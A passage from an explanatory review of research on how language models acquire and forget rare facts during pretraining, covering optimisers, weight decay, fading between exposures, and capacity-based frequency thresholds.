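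Their experiment suggests that real models fall between these extremes. They trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, whose frequencies in the training data followed a power law. All the optimisers reached nearly perfect accuracy on the most frequent people. On rare people, Adam did clearly better than stochastic gradient descent, so its benefit extends to facts. But even with Adam, the model was much less accurate on rare people than on frequent ones.

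### Muon and the limits of equal treatment

Muon, a newer optimiser that developers increasingly use for large language models, narrowed that gap further. It treats a layer's gradient as a matrix, splits it into separate patterns of change, and gives them nearly equal strength before updating the weights. In the simplified models, each pattern corresponds roughly to a fact and its original strength depends on how often the fact appears, so equalising the strengths lets the model learn common and rare facts at about the same speed. Li and colleagues proved that the loss on every fact then falls exponentially at the same rate.

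In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Muon learned the rare people faster and more accurately than Adam did. Most of this gain came from using Muon on the feed-forward layers and two of the attention matrices, where earlier research had found that models store facts. Using Muon only on the other attention matrices helped little. The model's size and the training data were the same for each optimiser, so a shortage of capacity can't explain why one learned more of the rare facts than another. This is some of the best evidence that the size of the training signal matters for facts as well as words.

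The proofs for Muon by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues assume at least as many dimensions as facts, so that each fact can have a direction to itself. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, dropped this assumption and let the facts far outnumber the dimensions. They suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^(−α). With d dimensions and a batch of B examples, the number of items that the model can recall after one step is, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

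- for gradient descent, the smaller of d^(1/(2α)) and B^(1/α)
- for Muon, the smaller of d^(1 + 1/(2α)) and B^(1/α)

With 1,000 dimensions, α = 1.5 and an unlimited batch, these formulas give about 10 items for gradient descent and 10,000 for Muon. With a batch of 2,048 examples, Muon's figure falls to about 160, because rarer items are unlikely to be in the batch. An optimiser can strengthen the signal from a rare fact when it is one of the 2,048 examples in a batch, but it can't shorten the 488,000 steps between the fact's appearances.

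Muon's advantage may also shrink as training goes on. Kim and colleagues found that Muon stores far more in the first few steps, but that both methods later approach the same maximum at similar speeds. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) describes the pattern across earlier studies as "fast-then-slow" and notes that most of the theory covers only early training, typically in toy models. It is uncertain how much of the benefit for rare facts would remain at the end of a full-scale run.

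### Weight decay

Most training recipes for large models also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Updates from frequent words keep pushing the weights those words use back up, but updates from rare words seldom occur, so weight decay should do more to weaken what the model learns about rare words.

Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero tested this in *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) by training four models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews. They compared the ordinary average loss with a balanced loss that counts every distinct token equally, however often it occurs.

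| Weight decay | Average loss | Balanced loss | Accuracy per distinct token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 98.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71 |

At the highest setting in the table, the balanced loss is about two and a half times its value without weight decay, while the average loss is a third higher. A developer who tracked only the average loss would miss most of the damage. At a weight decay of 0.1, a common choice for large models, the balanced loss rises by 6 per cent. Accuracy hardly changes at any setting, so the models still rank the right token first almost every time but give it a lower probability.

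These losses are measured on the training text, and the smaller models went through the 25,000 reviews about 26 times, so they saw even a token that occurs only once in the reviews about 26 times. In a single pass through a large corpus, a rare fact may not appear a second time to restore what weight decay removes. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that gets no other updates loses half its size in about 23,000 steps. Real schedules lower the learning rate over time, which slows the decay. But few weights go that long without other updates, and updates from other examples may undo what a rare example taught well before decay does.

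## The view that rare examples are overwritten before they recur

With 2,048 sequences in a batch, a fact that appears in one of every billion sequences recurs only after about 488,000 updates. In between, updates from other text that uses the same weights may undo the change made by the last exposure. If nothing remains by the time the fact recurs, the model has to start again, and longer training on the same mixture will never teach it the fact. This argument differs from the gradient-share argument, which concerns how far one exposure moves the weights.

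### How the trace of an exposure fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this fading step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They used OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. To ensure the facts were new to the models, the researchers had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed training from checkpoints of models with one and seven billion parameters, using the original data and inserting the passages into some batches.

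Forty passages appeared once. Another forty appeared ten times, word for word, at intervals of 100 steps, and the last forty appeared ten times in different paraphrases. Training then continued for 1,500 steps without any of them. Throughout, the researchers tracked the log probability the model assigned to the last few words of test sentences. Some sentences copied a passage, some reworded it, and some combined several of its statements.

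The passage's log probability jumped after each exposure and then fell back. If the passage recurred before the gain had disappeared, the next jump started from a higher level. Jumps were larger in the seven-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but they were no larger in checkpoints that had trained on more text.

When the researchers plotted the share of the gain that remained against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last peak, the points fell close to a straight line:

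share left after t₂ steps = share left after t₁ steps − a × log(t₂/t₁)

They call this a power law, although it is linear in log time. They don't state the base of the logarithm, but only base 10 agrees with their other figures. A decay constant a of 0.25 therefore means the model loses another 25 percentage points of the gain each time the elapsed time grows tenfold. The constants for the seven-billion-parameter model are listed below, where higher values mean faster fading.

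| Exposures | Test sentence | After 170 billion tokens | After 500 billion | After 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical | Copied | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Ten identical | Reworded | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Ten identical | Combined | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Ten paraphrases | Copied | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Ten paraphrases | Reworded | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Ten paraphrases | Combined | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

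Identical copies produced a larger gain than paraphrases, but in most rows that gain also faded faster, so the two groups ended up at a similar level. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why removing duplicates from training data improves models. However, the advantage of paraphrases is not well established, because it largely disappeared in runs with smaller batches and did not appear in the one-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens. The slower fading in the last checkpoint seems to come from its lower learning rate, since it did not appear when all three checkpoints trained at the same constant rate.

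### The longest gap a fact can survive

Extending the fitted line to zero gives the time after which none of the gain would remain. Chang and colleagues infer that a model can't learn a fact that recurs at longer intervals than this, and they call the limit the "learnability threshold". For copied sentences and identical exposures at 500 billion tokens, they report the logarithm of the threshold as 11.02. If the logarithm is natural, the threshold is about 61,000 tokens, less than 2 per cent of a single batch. If it is base 10, the threshold is 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps. A fact found in one of every billion sequences recurs about 20 times too seldom to meet the base-10 threshold, while one found in 100,000 of every billion recurs every five steps and meets it.

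The limit is very uncertain. Across the checkpoints, test sentences and types of exposure, the crossing points for the seven-billion-parameter model range from about 17,000 to 270,000 steps, and the researchers extrapolated all of them from 1,500 steps of measurement. They also note that the true limit probably varies with the kind of fact.

Meeting the limit doesn't guarantee that the model can answer a question, since the experiment measured probabilities and didn't test whether the model could produce the fact. Chang and colleagues suppose that the probability of a frequent enough fact keeps building up until the model can state it. But if each exposure adds the same gain and each gain runs out after 25,000 steps, the total levels off. With a decay constant of 0.25, a fact that recurs every 2,500 steps would retain about 0.9 times the gain from one exposure just before each recurrence.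 A fact that recurs every 250 steps would retain about ten times the gain from one exposure. Many facts may therefore leave a lasting trace but never be learned well enough for the model to state them, however long training continues under the same conditions.

Reducing the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128 lowered the crossing point from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. Most of this difference arises because the smaller batch gives 16 times as many updates for the same amount of text. The crossing point fell only from about 25,000 steps to 11,000. The count in tokens matters more to a developer, because the corpus determines how much text lies between two mentions of a fact.

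The *LongTail-Swap* results are hard to reconcile with this kind of limit. Models trained on the larger corpus did better on rare words with the same number of occurrences, although the gaps between occurrences were ten times as long on average. What the models learned about the surrounding words may have made up for the longer gaps.

### Longer measurements

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues followed single exposures for about ten times as long. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, a newer model with one billion parameters, and inserted thousands of documents. The documents came in matched pairs, and a coin flip decided which of the two the model saw. The control was the developers' original run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions.

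For documents that the model saw once, 68 per cent of the peak gain in log probability remained after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39 per cent after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19 per cent after 12,000 to 16,000. The researchers had a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, so their first reading came about 500 steps after the exposure on average and missed the actual peak. If the line with a crossing point at 25,000 steps is rescaled to treat the gain remaining at 500 steps as the full gain, it gives 72, 41 and 15 per cent at the midpoints of the three ranges. The two experiments differ in model, text and learning rate, so such a close match is partly luck, but it is some reason to trust the line well beyond the 1,500 steps it is based on.

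Documents from the first 4,000 steps and documents from the last few thousand ended with almost the same gain, about 0.018 per token, so testing only the finished model would have shown no sign of fading. The early documents had reached a larger peak gain but kept only 21 per cent of it, while the late ones kept 82 per cent of a smaller peak. This happened because the learning rate fell to zero over the run. Later exposures taught the model less, but less training followed to undo them. Banaei and colleagues also found that the final gain grew in proportion to the number of copies, up to the 32 they tested, which fits the assumption that separate exposures add up.

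Other experiments tested whether a single exposure has a lasting effect. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 copies of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and changed one row of text in one batch at step 200 of 9,536. Runs that shared a random seed were identical up to that point. Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a passage predicted it better than those that had not, for both passages and in all eight seeds. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference, but their test was too coarse to establish complete loss. For one passage, it could detect only effects above 0.025, compared with an effect of 0.039 after fifty steps. For the other, it could detect only effects above 0.079, so it would have missed even the earlier effect of 0.044. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) measured the effect for whole batches. The model's loss on a batch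 dropped sharply after training on it, then returned to the level of a model that had never seen it.

Facts that occur naturally in the training data show a less regular pattern. *LMEnt* (2025) tracks which facts a model learns and forgets over stretches of 20,000 steps. The model did better on frequent facts overall, but it also learned 8 per cent of the facts that occurred only one to ten times in a stretch, and forgot 5.2 per cent of those that occurred more than a thousand times. A fact counted as learned if the model correctly answered at least one question about it, so some of these changes may be due to luck.

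### What causes the fading

Weight decay would also make a trace fade, even without interference from other examples. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained a language model without weight decay to answer search queries by generating identifiers for web pages, and the model still forgot, so weight decay was not the cause in that case. How much it forgot depended on the sum of the learning rates over all the steps since the last exposure. The model had half forgotten a pairing of query and page when this sum reached about 0.42, and had lost it above about 0.56. *FOREVER* (2026) likewise argues that step counts measure time poorly, because some steps change a model much more than others. A limit of 25,000 steps therefore applies only to a particular learning rate.

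The effect of batch size is less clear. In *Octen-WebGR*, models learned more per exposure with larger batches, and the gain faded at the same rate as with smaller ones. Chang and colleagues instead found that models learned more with smaller batches, but the gain faded somewhat faster.

Weight decay probably contributes to overwriting where developers use it. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) finds that the way AdamW averages past updates largely determines how well a finished model retains each batch. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes most interference to facts about similar entities. Its evidence comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

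A fall in probability doesn't always mean that the model has lost the fact. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a model invented biographies and then trained it only on new people. Recall of some of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered even though those facts never reappeared, and then slowly declined. The researchers attribute the collapse to a shift that moved the representations of all the old facts in the same direction and hid the facts. They attribute the later decline to separate changes in each fact's representation. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model twenty facts one after another. For the facts the model could no longer produce at the end, the original statements still had a median of 69 per cent of the log probability they had gained.

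Both experiments trained the model on a narrow set of facts. When Palit and colleagues drew the new answers from the whole vocabulary, which is closer to ordinary training, the sudden collapse did not occur, but the model still showed the kind of gradual loss that the overwriting argument depends on.

### Which features a small model keeps

Fading alone doesn't explain why larger models do better on rare material. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that common tasks interfere less with rare ones in a larger model. They begin with a simplified model that learns several tasks at once. Each task has its own features, the directions in the input that help predict its answers. The model has room for N features in total, and the researchers call N its width.

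Suppose task k makes up a fraction π_k of the training data, and its j-th feature has strength λ_kj, meaning that learning the feature removes that much of the error on the task. Learning it then lowers the average loss by

u_kj = π_k × λ_kj

This product is the feature's utility. The researchers prove that the best model of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Take three tasks, A, B and C, with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each with features of strength 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The utilities are:

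| Task | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.6) | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.067 |
| B (0.3) | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.033 |
| C (0.1) | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.011 |

The most useful features, in order, are A1, B1, A2 and C1. A model of width 3 learns the first three and nothing of task C, while a model of width 4 also learns C1. C1 would remove 73 per cent of the error on task C, while A2 removes only 18 per cent of the error on task A. The narrower model still keeps A2 because task A is six times as common as task C.

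In simulations with 32 tasks, training models of six widths for ten times as long did not teach any of them the tasks they had failed to learn. Changing the mixture does help. If task C's share rises to 0.2 and the other two shrink in proportion, C1 has a utility of 0.2 and A2 only 0.133, so a model of width 3 learns C1 instead of A2. Models that run out of storage would also improve on one task while getting worse at another, and the capacity account leads to its own frequency threshold.

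### Why learned tasks stop pushing on the weights

The same theory describes how common tasks undo what the model learns from rare ones. A task moves the weights only through the part of it that the model's current features don't yet explain. If δ is this unexplained part for all the common tasks together, weighted by frequency, and μ is the utility of their most useful feature, the size of their combined gradient is at most

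2 × √(μδ)

When δ falls to a hundredth of its value, this upper limit falls to a tenth. The factor 1 − p has the same effect in next-token prediction. A larger model can learn the common tasks almost completely, after which updates from those tasks are too small to interfere much with anything else the model has learned.

Suppose a few examples of task C push a model of width 3 towards C1. To keep C1, the model would have to give up A2. This would raise its average loss, so later updates from task A reverse the change. A model of width 4 would only have to give up B2, which has a utility of just 0.075, so it keeps C1.

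The researchers also analyse the simplest case, where a common and a rare task compete for one neuron. With a learning rate of η, G updates from the common task multiply a small shift towards the rare task by about e^(−2ηG). At η = 0.01, about 14 per cent of the shift remains after 100 updates. This exponential decay is much more abrupt than the log-linear fading that Chang and colleagues measured. The two results may be compatible, because a real model spreads a fact over many weights, and a sum of exponentials with very different decay rates can look like a straight line in log time.

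Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of gaps between examples in their simulations by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then inserting enough examples in one batch to keep the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow models learned some of the task at each insertion and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide models retained enough for later insertions to add to it.

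### The runs with OLMo

The researchers then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and inserted examples of two artificial tasks. They picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. Each example was two of these tokens followed by an answer token. In the comparison task, the answer showed whether the first value was smaller than the second. In the addition task, the answer was the token whose value equalled the sum of the two, minus 100 if the sum was over 99. The researchers trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested them on the rest, so memorising the examples wasn't enough to pass. Each task appeared at frequencies ranging from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches.

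Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones. This could just reflect their greater skill with language, so the researchers also compared models at points in training where their loss on ordinary text was equal. In that comparison, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the comparison task when it was fairly common. When each batch contained only one example of the task, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones continued.

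In the spacing experiment, models were trained on one comparison example in every batch, 10 examples every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 examples every 100 batches, with the total held constant. Small gaps made almost no difference, but larger ones led to a higher loss on the task.

Overwriting would produce this result, but the design also changed how concentrated the examples were. AdamW, the optimiser in OLMo's training recipe, largely evens out the size of updates, so 100 examples in one batch don't move the weights 100 times as far as one example does. Part of the harm from larger gaps may therefore come from weaker learning at each insertion. More direct evidence comes from the periods between insertions, when larger models retained more of what they had learned.

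The researchers also looked for interference in the gradients. They selected the neurons that mattered most for the comparison task and computed the gradient of the task's loss over all 10,000 examples, which gives the direction in which the task pushes those neurons. They compared this direction with the gradient from ordinary text using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity averaged 0.00008 in the one-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09.

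The second figure is a positive average, so ordinary text mostly pushed the small model's neurons the way the task would have, which is the opposite of overwriting. Huang and colleagues nevertheless read it as a sign that ordinary text often conflicts with the task in a small model. The wide spread is better evidence for their reading, because the effect of ordinary text along the task's direction varied greatly from batch to batch and could outweigh the rare push from the task itself. In the larger model, ordinary text hardly affected that direction, and the full gradient had a similarity of 0.08 with the task when examples were present.

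The researchers acknowledge that they did not test larger models or models trained on far more text than is usual for their size, and that extremely rare tasks may behave differently. They regard their account as complementary to explanations based on what a model can represent or how efficiently it learns from data. Their tasks also differ from isolated facts. Examples of the comparison task reinforce one another because they all give evidence about the same hidden order, but the founding dates of other villages don't help a model learn when a particular village was founded.

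The evidence that larger models forget more slowly is weaker for facts. Chang and colleagues tested OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. At 500 billion tokens, the two models had nearly the same decay constants (0.24 and 0.25) for copied sentences after identical exposures. The estimated time until nothing remained was longer in the larger model, about 25,000 steps compared with 9,500, but OLMo's training schedule also gives that model a lower learning rate, which slows forgetting at any size.

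## The view that models run out of room for rare facts

A model's weights hold a limited amount of information, and training aims at a low average loss. On the capacity account, even a perfectly trained model would therefore do best by storing the information it uses most often and leaving out the rest. This account doesn't depend on weak gradients or overwriting, which are both shortcomings of training.

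### The cut-off

Suppose that fact i accounts for a fraction p_i of all mentions of facts in the training text, that storing any fact takes b bits, and that the model has C bits of capacity. Storing fact i lowers the loss by s bits at each mention, so it lowers the average loss by p_i × s. The model has room for C/b facts, so it minimizes the average loss by storing the C/b most frequent facts and nothing about the others. The frequency of the least frequent fact it stores is the model's frequency threshold.

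If facts differ in size, the best ones to store are those that save the most loss per bit of storage. With ideal storage, these are still the most frequent facts. A birthday with 365 equally likely dates takes about 8.5 bits to store and saves about 8.5 bits at each mention. A birthplace with 1,000 equally likely cities takes about 10 bits and saves about 10. In both cases, the average saving per stored bit is p_i, the fact's frequency.

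If a billion facts follow Zipf's law with exponent 1, the k-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/k. A model with 2 billion bits of storage, at 50 bits a fact, can store 40 million facts. If it stores the most common ones, the share of mentions they cover is the sum of 1/k over those 40 million facts divided by the sum over all billion. The sum of the first n terms is about ln n + 0.577, so the share is about 18.08/21.30, or 85 per cent.

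| Capacity (billion bits) | Facts stored (millions) | Share of facts (%) | Share of mentions (%) | Rarest stored fact, as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 | 74 | 1 in 85 million |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 85 | 1 in 850 million |
| 4 | 80 | 8 | 88 | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 20 | 400 | 40 | 96 | 1 in 8.5 billion |
| 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 in 21 billion |

Doubling the capacity from 2 to 4 billion bits doubles the number of facts the model stores but adds only about 3 percentage points to the share of mentions it covers. Accuracy on a quiz that drew on all billion facts equally would rise from 4 to 8 per cent. The average loss weights each fact by its mentions, so it would fall much less noticeably.

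The result depends heavily on the exponent, because a model gains less from storing rare facts when frequencies fall more steeply. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured an exponent of 1.23 for the frequencies of 65,026 scholarly concepts. With that exponent, the same 40 million facts would cover 99.2 per cent of mentions, and doubling the capacity would add only a quarter of a percentage point.

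A model with one billion parameters can store roughly two billion bits, at the rate of two bits per parameter that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) adopts. That would be enough for 40 million facts at 50 bits each, but the actual number would be lower because the model also has to store grammar and skills such as reasoning. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) analyse this competition for capacity mathematically in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*. Capacity used for general rules, or for a record of which examples were in the training set, is not available for facts that no rule predicts.

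Xu and colleagues also work out what happens if a model divides its limited storage among all the facts instead of dropping some. If true statements are very scarce among plausible ones and the model holds R bits per fact, a model that accepts every true statement must also accept at least a fraction 2^(−R) of the false ones. At 3 bits per fact, that is at least one false statement in eight.

### Pan and colleagues' optimal allocation

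Pan and colleagues use a two-part code, in which the first part is the model's weights and the second is the corrections to its predictions. They ask how short the corrections can be for a given size of the weights. The Kolmogorov structure function gives this minimum length for each size. No program can compute the function in general, so they use it to motivate their theory and don't try to measure it.

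Their example is a string of 0s and 1s in three stretches. The first alternates, the second has a 1 at every prime-numbered position, and the third is random. A very small model can capture only the alternation. Once the model has room for a program that generates primes, the code for the second stretch suddenly gets shorter. A larger model can use its extra room only to memorise the random stretch, almost bit by bit. Similarly, as a model trained on text gets more room, it first captures grammar, because every sentence uses it, then common facts, and then rarer ones.

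The two-part code alone gives little reason to drop a rare fact. Storing a 50-bit fact adds 50 bits to the first part and removes 50 from the second at each mention, so if the corpus mentions the fact twice, storing it shortens the total code by 50 bits. Rare facts don't fit because the developer fixes the size of the first part in advance and more frequent material fills it.

To turn this idea into theorems, Pan and colleagues need a description of where text comes from. Their Syntax-Knowledge model generates each sentence by choosing a piece of knowledge and then a way of expressing it, such as "was born on" or "entered the world on". The stock of expressions is finite. The stock of knowledge keeps growing, through a random process usually described as a restaurant. Each new customer either joins an occupied table, with a probability that rises with the number of people there, or starts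 a new one. Each table stands for a cluster of knowledge, and each customer for one mention of it. With n customers seated at K tables, the probabilities are

- (N_k − d) / (n + β) for joining table k, which has N_k customers
- (β + dK) / (n + β) for starting a new table

where d and β are constants. With d = 0.8, β = 1 and 1,000 customers at 100 tables, a table of 200 attracts the next customer with a probability of 20 per cent, and a new table does so with a probability of 8 per cent. Popular clusters become more popular while new ones keep appearing. In the long run, the frequency of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to k^(−a), where a = 1/d, or 1.25 in this example.

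This process makes facts slower to learn than grammar even without a limit on capacity. In Pan and colleagues' upper bound on the excess loss per sentence, the part due to grammar is inversely proportional to the amount of data, while the part due to knowledge is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 1 − d. With d = 0.8, ten times as much data cuts the grammar part by 90 per cent and the knowledge part by 37 per cent.

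They then add the capacity limit. Let m_k be the number of bits the model spends on cluster k, and D_k(m_k) the excess loss that remains on questions about it. The best model solves the problem

minimise Σ p_k D_k(m_k), subject to Σ m_k ≤ C and m_k ≥ 0

Pan and colleagues assume that D_k falls exponentially as the model spends more bits. In the simplest case, each bit halves the remaining loss. At the optimum, one more bit must be worth the same wherever the model spends bits, since otherwise moving a bit from one cluster to another would lower the total. This gives

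m_k = log₂(p_k / p₀) if p_k is above p₀, and 0 otherwise

where p₀ is the frequency threshold. A cluster eight times as common as the threshold gets 3 bits, and one about a thousand times as common gets 10. Unlike the simple cut-off, this solution allows for partial knowledge. It still gives nothing at all to clusters below the threshold.

When frequencies follow k^(−a), the threshold is proportional to C^(−a) and the total excess loss to C^(−(a−1)). Every cluster above the threshold contributes about equally to the remaining loss, while those below it contribute in proportion to their frequency. Plain gradient descent with no capacity limit produces the same pattern partway through training, because each item it has learned well contributes about 1/t to the loss at training time t. A plot of loss against frequency for a single model therefore can't show whether the model lacks room or was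 trained too briefly.

The theorem describes an ideal model that has access to the true distribution of the data and is limited only by its capacity. Whether ordinary training comes close to this ideal is an empirical question.

### Small models that train for long enough

To test the theory, Pan and colleagues generated profiles of 400,000 invented people with six attributes each, such as birth city and employer. How often each person appeared followed a power law, with a default exponent of 1.2. The researchers trained models with between 3.4 and 253 million parameters on four passes through 1.45 billion tokens. Small models learned facts about only the people who appeared most often, and larger models gradually added rarer ones.

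A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently failed on facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however many passes it made through the data. Lack of repetition is an unlikely explanation, because given the batch size, a fact at the threshold came up at least once every 180 steps or so, although a model this small may forget quickly. The model also had less room for facts than you would expect from its parameter count. It had four layers with 128 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so roughly nine tenths of its parameters were in the table that turns tokens into vectors.

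When every person appeared equally often, accuracy on most attributes stayed near zero up to a critical model size and then rose rapidly. The capacity account predicts this sharp change, since facts of equal frequency all become worth storing at the same model size. However, the models learned a person's university subject before attributes with more possible answers, though under ideal storage the benefit per bit of storage would be the same for both. Even the smallest models named the right employer city 7 per cent of the time, because they gave the most common answer, New York, where 7 per cent of the employers were located.

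In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues tested whether new facts displace old ones. They filled models to different fractions of their capacity and then taught them facts about new people, with old profiles making up 80 per cent of the training mixture. The models learned all the new facts. When the new material had the same format as the old, accuracy on the old facts was 99.6 per cent in a half-full model, 96.5 per cent in one that was 90 per cent full and 94.5 per cent in a full one. When the new material was in question-and-answer form, the figures were 100, 93.3 and 89.9 per cent. A storage limit should cause more displacement as a model fills up, as happened here. Overwriting could also contribute, because a fuller model has less unused room for changes that can be made without damaging old facts.

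Pan and colleagues also trained models on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and tested them on PopQA. Small models again failed on less popular answers, and the popularity threshold below which models failed fell as they grew. The researchers inferred from how the loss fell with data and model size that knowledge in this corpus follows a power law with an exponent between 1.35 and 1.5. This indirect estimate is somewhat steeper than Smith and colleagues' figure for scholarly concepts.

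### Sudden jumps in what a model learns

Developers often add a small amount of fact-rich text, such as Wikipedia, to much more web text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied what models learn from the smaller part. They mixed invented biographies with FineWeb-Edu and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each biography gave five facts about a person, in sentences whose order and wording varied. A model had to complete a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right answer.

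When the researchers kept the mixture fixed and increased the model's size, accuracy stayed near zero and then climbed quickly above 60 per cent. Changing the mixture had a similar effect. These are the averages over three runs for a model with 70 million parameters and a set of 320,000 biographies:

| Biographies' share of the training text (%) | Accuracy on the biographies (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 |
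| 20 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 7.3 |
| 35 | 27.5 |
| 40 | 40.4 |
| 45 | 58.1 |

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing training to packing a knapsack. Someone with a bag of fixed size takes the items with the most value per unit of space, and here the value of a bit is the reduction in average loss it brings. For the biographies this value is constant. If they make up a share r of the mixture and each fact accounts for a share p of the biographies, every bit spent on them lowers the average loss by rp until the model has stored them all. For web text the value of a bit declines, since a model captures the most useful patterns first. The researchers assume that the loss on web text falls with capacity M as

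constant + A × M^(−α)

so that the next bit spent on it is worth (1 − r) × Aα × M^(−α−1). A small model therefore spends everything on web text, because even its last bit there lowers the loss by more than rp. Once M is large enough for the two values to be equal, any extra capacity goes to the biographies until the model knows all of them. The jump looks sudden if the biographies contain little information compared with what the model has already taken from the web text.

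If models run out of room for rare facts, longer training should not always make up for a smaller share of biographies, as it would if too few exposures were the only problem. Training for proportionally longer was enough when the biographies made up more than 40 per cent of the text, but below that, the training time needed grew much faster. At 25 per cent, the 70-million-parameter model took more than twice as long to reach 40 per cent accuracy as predicted by even an exponential curve fitted to the larger shares. At 20 per cent, it still scored near zero after 512 billion tokens, by which time it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

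In that run, a biography recurred about every 170 million tokens. Chang and colleagues' results imply a limit of 105 billion tokens between exposures for a seven-billion-parameter model, which is some 600 times as long. Forgetting between exposures could explain the failure only if the small model forgot far faster than the larger one. Batch size also made little difference. If updates from other text erased the facts, doubling the batch size might matter because it halves the number of updates between exposures, but it also halves the number of updates that teach the facts.

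Gu and colleagues found similar jumps when models learned to calculate the slope of a line or to pick the largest of 30 numbers, which fits the storage explanation less well. In the second task, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60 per cent accuracy after fewer than 3,500 examples, out of 10⁶⁰ possible lists, so it must have learned a general method. Such a method should take very few bits and reduce loss on every example, so it would be one of the first things a model with limited room would store. The threshold for this task looks more like a difficulty in learning the method than a shortage of room for it.

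### How the threshold falls with size

The knapsack argument also predicts how rare a fact can be before a model of a given size fails to learn it. Setting the two values of a bit equal gives

frequency threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

where α is the exponent for the loss on web text. Pan and colleagues' theory gives the same relation. Their loss falls with an exponent of a − 1 and their threshold with an exponent of a, which is again one more.

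To check the prediction, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of decreasing frequency, which together made up 1 per cent of the training text. They defined each model's threshold as the frequency of the first group on which it scored below 80 per cent. The threshold fell as model size increased, with an exponent of 1.152. The predicted exponent was 1.283, which is 1 plus the exponent for the loss on web text (0.283). At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are 14 times as rare, while the prediction was 19 times.

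The agreement is fairly good, and more informative than the general finding that larger models know more rare facts, because one measurement predicts another. The researchers also looked for thresholds in three families of released models (Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2) using PopQA, with Wikipedia page views in place of frequency. Thresholds again fell roughly as a power of model size, though at a different rate in each family. The researchers expect the jumps to be less visible in ordinary text, where facts vary in difficulty as well as frequency.

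Smith and colleagues give a more gradual picture. They asked 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and an automated system checked the titles, authors and other details. The quality of the answers followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(A log₁₀ P + B log₁₀ S + G)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and A, B and G are fitted constants. The logistic function, σ, converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60 per cent of the variation across all the models, and 74 to 94 per cent within single families.

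Their explanation treats limited capacity as noise. A model with more facts than dimensions has to represent them in overlapping directions, so recalling one fact also partly activates others. Recall succeeds when a fact's signal exceeds this noise. Larger models have less overlap and so less noise, and more frequent facts have a stronger signal, so capacity and training signal can partly make up for each other. This explanation also yields a power law between the frequency threshold for recall and model size, so the power law alone doesn't establish the knapsack explanation. The exponent depends on how signal strength grows with frequency, which the study did not measure. The smooth curve also doesn't rule out sharp thresholds for individual facts, since each topic mixes facts of many frequencies.

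### Learning more facts from less data

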